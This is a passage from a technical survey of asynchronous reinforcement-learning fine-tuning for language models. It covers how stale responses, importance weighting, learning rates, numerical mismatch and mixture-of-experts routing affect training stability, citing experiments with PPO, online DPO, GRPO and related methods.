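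The main measure is the gold win rate, the share of posts for which the gold model scores the policy's summary above the human one. Before reinforcement learning, it was 25.4% for the Pythia model with 410 million parameters, 26.8% for the one with 1 billion and 35.2% for the one with 2.8 billion. The team also measured how far the policy drifted from the supervised model it started as, using the perplexity of the policy's summaries under that model as a stand-in for KL divergence. Perplexity rises as the summaries become less probable under the supervised model. Each run made 256 updates on 512 samples each, or about 131,000 samples, and no summary could exceed 128 tokens.

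To control the age of the data, the policy generated $N$ mini-batches at once and then trained on them one after another, so staleness ranged from 0 to $N-1$ updates. With $N=64$, the policy generated 32,768 samples at a time, the whole run had only four rounds of generation, and staleness averaged 31.5 updates. Generation and training did not overlap, which separated the effect of age from the other effects of an asynchronous system.

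PPO's win rate was highest at $N=1$, nearly as high at $N=2$, and then fell as $N$ grew, in what the paper describes as a logarithmic drop-off. However, the runs for all values of $N$ lay on roughly the same curve of win rate against drift. Old data slowed PPO's progress along this curve without increasing the drift needed to reach a given win rate. Extra updates might therefore recover some of the loss, but the experiment did not test this because every run had the same budget.

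### Which losses keep learning

The comparison between losses covered PPO, RLOO and online DPO, all with 410-million-parameter models. PPO performed best on fresh data, but both PPO and RLOO lost much of their performance as the data aged. Online DPO degraded far less. At $N=4$ it achieved a higher win rate with less drift than the other two, and at $N=64$ only online DPO still learned a reasonable amount.

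RLOO did poorly even though the team had strengthened it. The ordinary RLOO loss contains no reference to the policy that wrote the response. An earlier method, Contrastive Policy Gradient, replaces $\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ with $\log\big(\pi_\theta(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{old}}(y\mid x)\big)$, but this leaves the gradient unchanged, because $\pi_{\text{old}}$ does not depend on the weights under training. Noukhovitch and colleagues instead multiplied the advantage by the importance ratio of the whole response and clipped it as PPO does:

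$$\mathcal{L}=-\min\big(wA,\;\mathrm{clip}(w,1-\varepsilon,1+\varepsilon)A\big),\qquad w=\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y\mid x)}$$

At $N=16$, the uncorrected version's win rate fell to zero, while the corrected version kept learning. The main comparison used the corrected version, and online DPO still beat it on old data.

Online DPO may be more robust to old data because it uses two summaries of each post. Noukhovitch and colleagues tested this with a control called Best-of-2, which also samples two summaries but fine-tunes the policy only on the one with the higher reward. Its loss is $-\log\pi_\theta(y^+\mid x)$, with no term for the worse summary. Best-of-2 lost performance on old data too, so a second sample is not enough to explain the robustness. The researchers suggest that it may come from online DPO's contrastive loss, which raises the probability of the better summary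 relative to the worse one.

Contrast is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because RLOO with two responses is contrastive as well. The paper's main text describes RLOO as drawing one response per prompt, but its appendix sets the number to two, the minimum that RLOO's baseline requires. With two responses, the gradients of uncorrected RLOO and online DPO point in the same direction for each pair and differ only in their weight:

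$$\begin{aligned}\nabla\mathcal{L}_{\text{RLOO}}&=-\tfrac12\,(r^+-r^-)\,\big[\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y^+\mid x)-\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y^-\mid x)\big]\\ \nabla\mathcal{L}_{\text{online DPO}}&=-\beta\,\sigma(-m)\,\big[\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y^+\mid x)-\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y^-\mid x)\big]\end{aligned}$$

Here $m$ is the quantity inside the sigmoid of the DPO loss, which grows as the policy favors the better response more strongly than the reference policy does. The factor $\sigma(-m)$ is 0.5 at the start and about 0.12 once $m$ reaches 2, so a pair has little further influence after the policy has learned from it. RLOO's weight stays the same however far the policy has moved, unless clipping removes the update. The gradual fading in DPO could matter as much as the contrast, and none of the runs tests the two effects separately.

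The ranking may also depend on the settings. The paper lists the same learning rate for all three losses and no adjustment for $N$, so a smaller learning rate might have helped PPO with old data. *Trajectory Balance with Asynchrony* (Bartoldson, Venkatraman and colleagues, 2025) reports better results than asynchronous online DPO on the same summarization task, using a different loss and a replay buffer.

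Errors in the code can change such a ranking. In *Probe the Harness*, Pan (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on GSM8K, a set of elementary mathematics problems with automatically checked answers. When the generator received new weights only every 96 updates, PPO peaked at 73% to 74% accuracy and then fell below 30% in all three runs, while a new method stayed at 75% to 77%. The training library had been computing PPO's ratio against probabilities that the learner had just recalculated. With one update per batch, this ratio is exactly 1, so the clipping never took effect, however old the data was. When Pan used importance weights based on the generator's recorded probabilities and capped them at 2, accuracy ended between 76% and 79%, level with the new method. A similar check would be useful for the summarization result, since that ranking comes from a single code base.

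### Larger policies and larger reward models

Noukhovitch and colleagues next varied the size of the models, using online DPO with values of $N$ from 1 to 64. With the reward model fixed at 410 million parameters, old data harmed larger policies less. For the 410-million-parameter policy, results varied widely with $N$, and some runs ended far from the best combination of win rate and drift. The 2.8-billion-parameter policy's worst run, at $N=64$, was still close to its best.

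A larger reward model did not make the win rate less sensitive to the age of the data. With the policy fixed at 410 million parameters, reward models of 1 and 2.8 billion parameters let it reach the same win rate with less drift, which is a sign of less over-optimization. But at $N=64$ the smallest reward model gave the highest win rate. Scoring old responses more accurately evidently doesn't make up for their age. This part of the study covers only a sevenfold range of sizes, and the largest policy is small by current standards, so it gives little basis for estimating how much age a much larger policy could tolerate.

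### Using the idle hardware, and what it costs in drift

The actual asynchronous runs used the one-update lag, with one A100 GPU generating text and three training the model. At all three model sizes, online DPO reached the same final win rate and drift as synchronous training, and the 2.8-billion-parameter run was about 25% faster. Part of that speedup came from generating text with vLLM, a specialized generation library, while the synchronous runs used the slower training library for both generation and training. In the paper's test on a 7-billion-parameter model, vLLM generated text 12 times as fast as the training library.

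When generation is the slower stage, the learner can use its idle time to make several updates on the same mini-batch. With two or three updates instead of one, the 410-million and 1-billion-parameter models reached a higher win rate from the same number of summaries. But at all three model sizes, the policy drifted further from its starting point to reach a given win rate.

When training is slower than generation, the generator has time to generate more responses. Training the 2.8-billion-parameter model took twice as long as generating for it, so the team sampled four summaries per post instead of two and trained on only the best and the worst. The reward gap between the two summaries roughly doubled, and the policy learned faster. They halved both the learning rate and the number of updates and reached the same win rate in just over half the time of the basic asynchronous run. They reported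 a total speedup of 2.5 times over synchronous training. Training on the best and worst of four summaries also increased drift. The increase was smaller in larger models but still visible at 2.8 billion parameters.

Larger $N$ moved the PPO runs along the same curve of win rate against drift. Repeated updates and best-of-four pairs shifted the curve toward more drift at a given win rate, so comparing win rates alone would overstate their benefit.

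### The timed runs

In the largest test with preference rewards, the team trained a chatbot from Llama 3.1 8B. They first fine-tuned the model on No Robots, which contains 10,000 human-written demonstrations. For each prompt, they combined the human answer with three from the model, had GPT-4o judge all six pairs, and trained a reward model on these labels. They then ran online DPO for 100,000 samples on eight H100 GPUs, with responses of up to 1,024 tokens. This comparison is fairer than the one on summaries because both versions generated responses with vLLM on one GPU and trained on the other seven.

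GPT-4o preferred the model's answers to the human ones in 31.8% of cases before reinforcement learning and 57.2% after it, whether training was synchronous or asynchronous. The paper gives no error ranges, and the exact match is partly luck. GPT-4o also supplied the preference labels, so this is a test of AI feedback in which the same model labelled the training data and judged the results.

The team repeated the chatbot test with PPO and also trained Rho-1B, a 1-billion-parameter model, on GSM8K, with a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise.

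| Run | Result, synchronous and asynchronous | Minutes, synchronous and asynchronous | Time saved | Speed ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot, online DPO, main text | 57.2% and 57.2% | 230 and 142 | 38% | 1.62 |
| Chatbot, online DPO, appendix | 57.2% and 57.2% | 213 and 154 | 28% | 1.38 |
| Chatbot, PPO | 53.0% and 52.6% | 507 and 446 | 12% | 1.14 |
| GSM8K, online DPO | 52.2% and 52.6% | 218 and 129 | 41% | 1.69 |

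The paper reports that the asynchronous chatbot run was 38% faster and the mathematics run 68% faster, but these percentages measure different things. Based on the times in the main text, 38% is the share of time saved and 68% is the increase in speed. The mathematics run saved 41% of the time.

The appendix gives different times for the chatbot, which fit the measured step times better. Each of the synchronous run's 233 steps took 21 s for generation and 33 s for training, or about 209 minutes in total. Perfect overlap would cut this to 128 minutes, the time needed for training alone. In practice, running both stages at once slowed generation to 26 s and training to 39 s, for a total of 151 minutes. Noukhovitch and colleagues attribute the slowdown to Python, which executes only one thread at a time, and to the copying of weights and responses between the two processes. A speed ratio of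 about 1.4 is therefore the safer estimate for the chatbot.

PPO was fragile in the summarization test but lost almost nothing in its asynchronous run. The two results are compatible, because data in the asynchronous run was only one update old, and PPO had also done nearly as well at $N=2$ as at $N=1$. Still, *OPPO* (2025), which describes a way to speed up PPO training with a reward model, warns that existing asynchronous approaches risk harming convergence.

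### Refreshing the generator every few updates

Lanchantin and colleagues at Meta started from offline training with DPO. They built the preference pairs from the responses of a generator that received the learner's weights every $s$ updates. The settings ran from $s=1$, which is fully online, to no refresh at all, which is offline because the starting model writes every response. They call the cases in between "semi-online". Within each interval, staleness runs from 0 to $s-1$, just as it runs from 0 to $N-1$ in a round of $N$ mini-batches.

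All runs began with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. For the chat task, the team took 1,000 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, and scored the responses with Athene-RM-8B, an open reward model. They paired the best response to each prompt with the worst. The reward model tended to give longer responses higher scores, and responses grew longer during online and semi-online training, so the team selected checkpoints by length-adjusted reward. GPT-4 and GPT-4o judged the models on two benchmarks of open-ended requests, AlpacaEval 2.0 (with a correction for length) and Arena-Hard.

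| Training on chat prompts | AlpacaEval, GPT-4 judge | Arena-Hard, GPT-4 judge | AlpacaEval, GPT-4o judge | Arena-Hard, GPT-4o judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 27.3 | 21.3 | 32.0 | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | 53.2 | 38.3 | 39.4 | 38.2 |
| Semi-online DPO, $s=10$ | 81.6 | 59.4 | 61.1 | 43.0 |
| Semi-online DPO, $s=5$ | 78.7 | 60.7 | 58.5 | 49.8 |
| Online DPO, $s=1$ | 83.1 | 60.1 | 62.8 | 50.4 |
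| GRPO, on-policy | 75.2 | 55.0 | 59.1 | 54.3 |

The two middle column headings are swapped in the published table. The order here matches another table in the paper that repeats some of the GPT-4o figures. The swap also affects the average gains of online over offline DPO given in the text, 56.6% on AlpacaEval and 45.6% on Arena-Hard. With the columns in the right order, the gains are about 58% and 44%.

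Lanchantin and colleagues conclude that semi-online and online DPO perform similarly, and most of the table supports this. On three of the four measures, refreshing the generator every ten updates ($s=10$) achieved 93% to 97% of online DPO's gain over offline DPO. On Arena-Hard with GPT-4o as judge, it achieved only 39%, and the 95% confidence intervals for $s=10$ and online DPO do not overlap. Refreshing every five updates closed nearly all of that gap but gave lower AlpacaEval scores than $s=10$. This irregular pattern suggests that runs differ for reasons other than the age of the data, and the published error ranges cover only the evaluation, not variation between repeated training runs.

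The team also tried $s=100$ on the chat task and found it too unstable with the settings there. With batches of 32 prompts, a pass through all 1,000 prompts takes about 32 updates, so the policy would have seen each prompt about three times before the generator changed.

An interval of 100 worked well on mathematics. These runs used problems from NuminaMath. A program checked each answer, and each pair contained one correct and one incorrect response. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on three test sets.

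| Training on mathematics | Math500 | NuminaMath | AMC23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 47.4 | 33.9 | 23.7 |
| Offline DPO | 53.7 | 36.4 | 28.8 |
| Semi-online DPO, $s=100$ | 58.9 | 39.3 | 35.1 |
| Semi-online DPO, $s=10$ | 57.2 | 39.4 | 31.4 |
| Online DPO, $s=1$ | 58.7 | 39.6 | 32.9 |
| GRPO, on-policy | 58.1 | 38.8 | 33.6 |

The mathematics runs test the effect of data age less directly than the chat runs do. In the online and semi-online mathematics runs, the team updated the reference policy together with the generator, because with a fixed reference online DPO's responses sometimes became extremely short and its reward fell. Changing the update interval therefore changed both the age of the data and how long the policy stayed tied to the same reference. The chat runs kept the reference fixed, and they are also the runs that used a preference-trained reward model.

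The team ran GRPO only on-policy because GRPO assigns one advantage to the whole response, while the proof behind PPO's token-level ratios assumes a separate advantage for each token. Neither table therefore shows how GRPO performs when trained on old data.

The study also did not measure any time savings from running generation and training at the same time. Overlapping them would make the data older. If the generator writes the next $s$ batches while the learner trains on the current $s$, each batch waits an extra $s$ updates before use, so its staleness is between $s$ and $2s-1$ instead of between 0 and $s-1$. For $s=10$, that means 10 to 19 updates, which the chat runs did not cover. For $s=5$, the data would be 5 to 9 updates old, which is within the tested range but older on average than in those runs.

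### Agreement, later tests and gaps

Both studies found that DPO loses little when its responses are a few updates old and much more when they are very old or come only from the starting model. They do not agree on a safe number of updates, but their updates are too different to expect agreement. An update in the summarization study used 512 samples and a learning rate of $3\times10^{-6}$, while one in the chat study used 32 prompts and a rate of $10^{-6}$, so ten updates may move the policy by very different amounts. Similarly, in the model of collapse in *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO* (2026), the sum of the learning rates over the updates matters more than the lag under certain conditions.

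The closest later test with preference rewards is in *Humanline* (Liu, Muennighoff and Ethayarajh, 2025), which trained Llama3-8B-Instruct on UltraFeedback prompts and scored its responses with ArmoRM, another open reward model. Online DPO did best with new responses generated once per 1,024 prompts, or about every 32 updates. Generating at every update was slower and gave worse results. The 32-update interval did not hurt GRPO either, in contrast to PPO's decline on summaries. However, the GRPO runs used only two responses per prompt, and the reference policy changed along with the generator. The paper states these findings but does not publish scores for the different intervals.

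Their main results do include scores for what they call online training, which used this 32-update interval. Its win rates were 1.3 to 1.6 times those of offline training on other models' responses, so moderately old data can keep a large advantage over a fixed dataset. On mathematics, with rewards for correctness and formatting, plain GRPO did significantly worse when responses were generated every 64 updates instead of every update.

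An earlier paper, *BPO* (2024), suggests the reference policy as one reason results differ. Its version of DPO keeps the policy close to the model that generated the current pairs instead of the original starting model. Collecting new pairs more often improved this method on TL;DR and on a dataset of helpfulness preferences. With only two rounds of collection, it beat ordinary on-policy DPO on TL;DR and matched it on helpfulness. How old the data can be for DPO therefore depends partly on which model serves as the reference.

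Other researchers have repeated the $N$ mini-batch test with verifiable rewards, where answers are checked automatically. *Align and Filter* (2026) trained a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model on GSM8K and confirmed that accuracy falls as $N$ rises above 1. *Gibbs-Gap Policy Optimization for Off-Policy RL with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) used a loss without importance ratios on a 1.7-billion-parameter model, and accuracy stayed between 46.3% and 46.6% from $N=8$ to $N=128$. These tests show that sensitivity to data age also depends on the loss when rewards are verifiable, but they don't establish that the newer loss would perform as steadily with a reward model that the policy can exploit.

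The two main studies cover models of up to 8 billion parameters and, for preference rewards, responses of up to 1,024 tokens. Larger policies tolerated older data better in the summarization test, so models beyond this size may tolerate it better still. Asynchronous systems save the most time on long responses, but older data may do more harm there because small differences in token probabilities have more room to accumulate.

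These experiments also lacked human raters. A reward model scored every response during reinforcement learning, and another model judged the responses in the final evaluations. If people labeled the new responses, collecting a round of preferences could take days, and the policy would have to make many updates between rounds. The closest evidence for that case is *BPO*'s result with two rounds of collection. *BPO* recommends the method for projects that hire human annotators, but its own comparisons used what the paper calls an oracle to decide which response was better.

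## Why training on old responses becomes unstable

Training on old responses can make updates biased or noisy. If the update treats old responses as samples from the current model, it averages over the wrong distribution, and more data does not remove the resulting bias. Weighting the responses by importance ratios removes the bias but makes the update noisy, because a few responses get most of the weight. Either problem can contribute to a collapse, an abrupt and severe fall in reward during training.

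### Bias and noise in a single update

In the earlier example of a prompt with one curt and one polite response, the old policy wrote the polite one 20% of the time, and the current policy writes it 50% of the time. Suppose a reward model gives the polite response 2 points and the curt one 1, and a single parameter controls the choice between them. Under REINFORCE without a baseline, each polite response adds half its reward to that parameter's gradient, and each curt response subtracts half its reward. Fresh responses give an average gradient of $0.5\times1-0.5\times0.5=0.25$, which makes the model more polite. Old responses give $0.2\times1-0.8\times0.5=-0.2$, which makes the model curter even though the curt response scores lower, because it appears four times as often as the polite one.

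Subtracting the old responses' average reward of 1.2 as a baseline gives 0.16, which has the right sign but is too small. Weighting the two responses by their importance ratios, 2.5 and 0.625, gives the correct value, 0.25.

These ratios can become extreme for real responses because the ratio for a whole response is the product of its token ratios. If the learner's log-probability exceeds the generator's by 0.01 at every token, the ratio is $e^{2}\approx7.4$ for a 200-token response and about 22,000 for a 1,000-token response.

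The effective sample size (ESS) measures how much such weights shrink a batch:

$$\text{ESS}=\frac{\big(\sum_i w_i\big)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

With equal weights, the effective sample size (ESS) is the number of responses. In a batch of eight where seven responses have a weight of 1 and one has 7.4, it is $14.4^2/61.8\approx3.4$. One response supplies about half the total weight, and the update is roughly as noisy as an average over 3.4 responses. This interpretation assumes that the weights are only weakly correlated with the gradients. ESS also counts only responses in the batch. If the current policy gives high probability to a response that the old policy almost never produced, that response will usually be missing, and ESS will overstate how reliable the batch is.

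In practice, some token ratios are above 1 and others below, so they partly cancel when multiplied. If the log-ratios of $T$ tokens were independent with standard deviation $s$, and their sum were roughly normal, the effective sample size (ESS) of a large batch would be about $e^{-s^2T}$ times the batch size. For $s=0.05$, ESS would be about 61% of the batch size with 200-token responses and 8% with 1,000-token responses. The learner's policy must therefore stay much closer to the policy that generated the responses when those responses are long.

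### A collapse with importance ratios

In *Stable Asynchrony*, a team at MIT and NVIDIA trained Qwen2.5-7B on MATH, a set of competition problems with automatically checked answers. Generators ran up to ten updates behind the learner, and each update used 512 responses. The loss used response-level importance ratios capped at 8, which delayed collapse longer than any other cap or filter the team compared.

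The run still collapsed. ESS, as a share of the batch, fell gradually and then steeply. The KL divergence between the generators and the learner shot up, and training reward and accuracy on 500 held-out problems fell sharply. The team saw the same sequence with Qwen2-1.5B on GSM8K at a lag of 12. On Countdown, a set of arithmetic puzzles with automatically checked answers, accuracy fell to nearly zero within about 50 updates.

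A falling ESS could be a symptom of instability as well as a cause, since the ratios spread out whenever the learner moves away from its generators for any reason. Comparing learning rates helps to separate the two. When the team cut the rate from $10^{-6}$ to $10^{-7}$, training was steadier at similar ESS levels, but it was slower and ended with lower accuracy. A low ESS evidently does the most harm when the learner also takes large steps.

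The team's remedy, variance controlled policy optimization (VCPO), shrinks the steps only when the weights become uneven. If $\rho$ is ESS divided by the batch size, the learning rate becomes

$$\eta_{\text{eff}}=\eta\sqrt{\rho_{\text{off}}/\rho_{\text{on}}}$$

where $\rho_{\text{off}}$ comes from the current batch and $\rho_{\text{on}}$ from a short on-policy run. The square root follows a rule of thumb for Adam, the usual optimizer: the learning rate can grow with the square root of the batch size. In the batch of eight, $\rho_{\text{off}}$ is 0.42, so with $\rho_{\text{on}}=1$ the learning rate shrinks by a factor of 0.65. For a tool-use task with long responses, where even on-policy weights were uneven, the team set $\rho_{\text{on}}$ to 0.55. The same batch would then get a factor of 0.87.

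VCPO's second part is a new baseline. Write $g_i$ for the gradient of a response's log-probability and $R_i$ for its reward. With exact importance ratios, the average of $w_ig_i$ is zero, so any constant baseline $b$ leaves the average update unchanged. The learner can therefore choose the $b$ that minimizes the noise, which means minimizing the average of $w_i^2(R_i-b)^2\|g_i\|^2$. Setting the derivative to zero gives

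$$b^*=\frac{\sum_i w_i^2\|g_i\|^2R_i}{\sum_i w_i^2\|g_i\|^2}$$

Suppose the heavily weighted response in the batch of eight earned a reward of 1, the others earned 0, and all gradients have the same length. With the average reward of 0.125 as the baseline, the heavy response's gradient is multiplied by $7.4\times0.875\approx6.5$. The new baseline of 0.89 reduces that multiplier to about 0.84. VCPO also caps its ratios, so the argument that the baseline adds no bias holds only approximately.

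Measuring each response's gradient separately normally requires a second backward pass. The team's implementation uses a single backward pass and adds 19% to the time per step.

| Task, all with automatic checks | Lag | Accuracy, synchronous and VCPO | GPU-hours, synchronous and VCPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown | 10 | 38.4% and 41.9% | 143.2 and 89.6 |
| MATH | 10 | 72.0% and 71.6% | 134.4 and 92.8 |
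| Competition mathematics with tool use | 2 | 26.7% and 27.8% | 420.2 and 168.9 |

The headline speedup of 2.5 comes from the tool-use result, where training took 42 hours instead of 105. Part of the speedup came from needing fewer updates, 220 instead of 300, and the rest from each update being about 1.8 times as fast.

In a stress test, VCPO stayed stable with a lag of up to 128 updates and matched synchronous training. The speedup leveled off at a lag of ten, so the extra lag had no practical benefit. But the test shows that very old data need not cause a collapse when the learner controls the noise, at least with exact rewards.

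### Learning rate and synchronization interval

A different set of experiments, which left the bias in place, produced the finding that the sum of the learning rates matters more than the lag under certain conditions. The researchers trained Llama 3.2 models with 1 and 3 billion parameters on MATH, again with automatic checks, using ordinary GRPO with no further correction for staleness. They tested every combination of three synchronization intervals and four learning rates and recorded the update at which the reward collapsed. Both models gave the same results.

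| Learning rate | Interval of 8 updates | Interval of 16 | Interval of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10^{-6}$ | 32 | 32 | 32 |
| $5\times10^{-7}$ | 64 | 64 | 64 |
| $2\times10^{-7}$ | stable | 160 | 160 |
| $10^{-7}$ | stable | stable | 320 |

Whether a run collapses depends on the interval $S$ multiplied by the learning rate $\eta$. Every run with a product of $1.6\times10^{-6}$ or less was stable, and every run at $3.2\times10^{-6}$ or more collapsed. The researchers conclude that the largest stable learning rate falls roughly as $1/S$. However, their grid is coarse, and the results, including some later runs at $S=32$, would also fit a decline as slow as $1/\sqrt S$ or somewhat steeper than $1/S$.

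The time of collapse follows a different rule. In every run that collapsed, collapse came when the learning rate multiplied by the number of updates reached $3.2\times10^{-5}$, whatever the interval. The agreement is exact partly because the researchers could date collapse only to the nearest synchronization. Qwen3-8B, which they tested at a single interval on another mathematics dataset, followed the same pattern, but the product was twice as large.

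A lower learning rate may therefore only postpone the failure. At an interval of 32, reducing the rate from $10^{-6}$ to $10^{-7}$ moved the collapse from update 32 to update 320, so a run of 200 updates at the lower rate would have seemed stable. At $8\times10^{-8}$, the 3-billion-parameter model trained for about 1,400 updates without collapsing. A proper test must run well past the point at which the cumulative learning rate would predict collapse. Measuring how closely successive gradients pointed in the same direction gave little warning near the stability boundary, because the measure rose only shortly before the collapse.

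Part of the explanation is a bound on the bias. Let $\theta_t$ be the learner's weights, $\phi_t$ the generators' copy, and $H(\theta,\phi)$ the average gradient at $\theta$ when the policy with weights $\phi$ writes the responses. If $H$ changes smoothly with $\phi$, then

$$\|H(\theta_t,\phi_t)-H(\theta_t,\theta_t)\|\le C\,\|\theta_t-\phi_t\|\le C\,U\,k_t\,\eta$$

where $k_t$ is the number of updates since the last synchronization, $U$ limits the size of an update before multiplication by the learning rate, and $C$ measures how strongly the gradient reacts to a change of generator. Since $k_t$ runs from 0 to $S-1$, the average of this limit grows in proportion to $(S-1)\eta$. It returns to zero at each synchronization.

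The bound limits the size of the bias but not its direction, so it cannot by itself predict a collapse. To do that, the researchers add a model with several further assumptions, including that the bias pushes the learner further in the direction it is already moving and that this direction persists after synchronization. In this model, the drift sustains itself when $S\eta$ is above a threshold. Because Adam rescales gradients, the speed of the drift is roughly proportional to the learning rate. If training fails once the weights have moved a fixed distance, the collapse therefore comes after a fixed cumulative learning rate.

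The experiments did not measure whether the bias reinforces the drift, and the researchers' calculations show that it does not always do so. For example, in very large groups, GRPO's division by the standard deviation reinforces drift on prompts the model solves less than half the time and counteracts it on easier ones. This effect disappears in groups of two or three.

Still, the collapses look more like the result of accumulated bias than bad luck. The researchers repeated the 3-billion-parameter runs at $S=32$ with three random seeds, and at each learning rate, all three seeds collapsed in the same round of generation. If a few extreme weights had caused these failures, the timing should have varied more. VCPO addresses a different case, in which the loss corrects most of the bias and noise becomes the main problem. Smaller steps help in both cases, but a rule that reacts to uneven weights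 cannot be expected to detect a steady drift.

These experiments also made one update per batch, so GRPO's clipping may have been inactive for the same reason Pan found with PPO. A further experiment could test whether the stability limits change when clipping uses the generator's recorded probabilities.

### Different probabilities from identical weights

The numerical mismatch between generation and training software comes from rounding. Computers round after each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different result. Generators process one token at a time in batches of changing size, while the learner processes whole responses at once. Their software also adds the numbers in different orders.

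Numerical mismatch between the generator and the learner can destabilize training even without staleness. *Diagnosing Training Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* trained Qwen3-30B-A3B on mathematics with REINFORCE, making one update per batch so that there was no staleness. With the standard generator, vLLM, training reward began to fall after step 280, from 0.574 to 0.255. With a generator whose probabilities matched the learner's bit for bit, it reached 0.753.

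Using the right importance ratio does not fully solve this problem, because the learner still computes its gradient with its own version of the probabilities. In the first ten steps of a GSM8K run with a 1.7-billion-parameter model, 17.3% of token probabilities moved in the direction opposite to the sign of their advantage, compared with none when using the exact generator.

A simpler remedy is to use a number format that rounds less. Qi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16*, trace the mismatch mainly to BF16, the usual 16-bit format. BF16 uses eight bits for the exponent and seven for the fraction, so the next number it can represent after 1 is about 1.008. FP16 uses five and ten, so its next number is about 1.001. In their measurements, switching to FP16 made the mismatch over whole responses about 24 times smaller.

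In one experiment, a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on 1,460 mathematics problems that it initially solved 20% to 80% of the time, so a sound method should bring its accuracy close to 100%. In BF16, ordinary GRPO peaked at 73% in one training library and 84% in another, then deteriorated. The only BF16 method that stayed stable reached 95%. A plain policy gradient with importance ratios reached 99% in FP16.

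The drawback of FP16 is its much smaller range of numbers. Very small gradients round to zero unless the software scales them up first, and very large models may produce values too big to represent. FP16 also does not fix staleness. In the GSM8K test in *Stable Asynchrony*, with a lag of 12, it delayed collapse but did not prevent it. That test used older GPUs known for larger numerical discrepancies, so both the discrepancies and staleness were present.

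The mismatch can also grow as training becomes unstable. Qi and colleagues found that it rose before every collapse. *Beyond Precision* (2026) treats the mismatch as an optimization failure tied to noisy gradients. Its method lowers the learning rate when responses suddenly become longer, which stabilized training and kept the mismatch down without changing the number format.

### Models that choose between experts

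In a mixture-of-experts model, each layer contains many small networks, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. When two experts have nearly equal scores, a rounding difference can change which one the router picks, and the token goes through a different computation. *Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared the experts chosen by the generation and training software on responses to 2,048 mathematics problems. About 10% of routing decisions differed, and 94% of tokens went to a different expert in at least one layer.

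Rollout routing replay reduces the mismatch between the generator and the learner by recording which experts the generator used and making the learner use the same ones. The learner still computes how much weight each expert gets, so the router keeps learning. Replay halved the KL divergence between the two programs, from $1.5\times10^{-3}$ to $7.5\times10^{-4}$, close to the $6.4\times10^{-4}$ of a comparable model without experts.

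With one update per batch and automatically checked mathematics answers, GRPO without replay collapsed at step 60 on one version of Qwen3-30B-A3B and at step 105 on another. With replay, both runs completed all 180 steps. On a software engineering task, replay prevented a collapse at about step 90 and raised the final score from 31.8 to 38.6. Training with replay took 3.45% longer.

Other systems benefit less from replay. In *Relax* (2026), replay reduced the mismatch by about 38% for the same base model, but reward followed the same path with and without it. Reducing the mismatch helps only if it was large enough to do damage. According to *Miles v0.1* (2026), replay may have only a limited effect in asynchronous training, where the two programs also differ for other reasons.

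*Router Drift Control* analyzes a bias that replay can introduce when responses are old. Suppose the generator sent a token to experts 2 and 7, but after several updates the router would choose 2 and 5. Replay trains expert 7, while the current model would use expert 5. Replay removes disagreement caused by rounding, but it also ties the learner to outdated routing choices. Even so, *Stale but Stable* (2026) got its best results by combining replay with a loss that limits updates more tightly as staleness increases.

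### What a learned reward and a KL penalty could change

All the collapse experiments above used verifiable rewards. A reward model trained on preferences could make the instability worse, because importance ratios correct for how often each response appears, but not for errors in its score. The responses with the largest weights are those that the current policy is much more likely to produce than the old one was. If the policy has begun to exploit the reward model, these responses may also have the most inflated scores, and a few of them could dominate an update.

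A learned reward could also hide the failure from reward-based monitoring, because the score can keep rising while real quality falls. In mathematics training, the reward drops when the policy stops solving problems. The responses in the preference experiments were fairly short, however, which limits how far the ratios can spread.

Preference training provides some evidence. Importance ratios fixed RLOO's failure in the summarization test by Noukhovitch and colleagues, which fits an explanation based on bias. Lanchantin and colleagues found that DPO on chat prompts was unstable at an interval of 100 updates. Neither experiment varied the interval and learning rate together, so neither tests whether the $S\eta$ rule applies to preference training.

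Preference training usually includes a KL penalty that keeps the policy close to its starting model. *Stable Asynchrony* left this penalty out of its main experiments. When it tested a penalty with a coefficient of 0.001 at a lag of 12, the run still collapsed, and its best accuracy was lower than without the penalty. The GRPO experiments on Llama and Qwen used a penalty with the same coefficient and also collapsed.

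Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, had more success with a coefficient of 0.005. They compared two estimates of the KL divergence, computed for each token from $q=\pi_{\text{ref}}/\pi_\theta$:

$$K_1=-\log q,\qquad K_3=q-1-\log q$$

The estimates $K_1$ and $K_3$ both have the right average on the policy's own responses. An implementation can subtract either estimate from the reward or add it to the loss, which makes four combinations. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on Countdown at lags of 5, 10 and 20, and Qwen2.5-7B on MATH at a lag of 10. Only subtracting $K_1$ from the reward and adding $K_3$ to the loss stabilized runs that were unstable without a penalty.

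Adding $K_1$ to the loss fails because its gradient is the gradient of the response's log-probability, which averages to zero over the policy's own responses. The term therefore adds noise and, on fresh data, no pull toward the starting model. The two stable forms are subtracting $K_1$ from the reward, as PPO-based RLHF normally does, and adding $K_3$ to the loss, as GRPO normally does. Subtracting $K_1$ from the reward gave better final results.

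The coefficient may explain why the penalty worked for Shah and colleagues and not in the other two cases, but the models, tasks and hardware also differed. None of the four forms is exact when the responses are old, because the penalty then measures drift on text that an earlier policy generated.

Some asynchronous systems instead penalize distance from the policy that generated the response. This constraint is different because that policy changes as the learner trains. *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report* (2026) describes how subtracting the summed log-ratio between the two policies from the reward can bias training toward responses of a certain length, because the sum depends on the response's length and staleness.

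More recent work has not tested the usual preference setup either. *Enabling Token-wise Importance Sampling in Off-Policy RLVR with Proximal KL Regularization* (2026) controls staleness carefully across several model sizes, but it too uses verifiable mathematics rewards and omits the KL penalty for moving away from the starting model. A direct test for preference feedback would vary the lag, learning rate and KL coefficient together and score the responses with a separate gold reward model.

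## Reweighting and clipping updates from old responses

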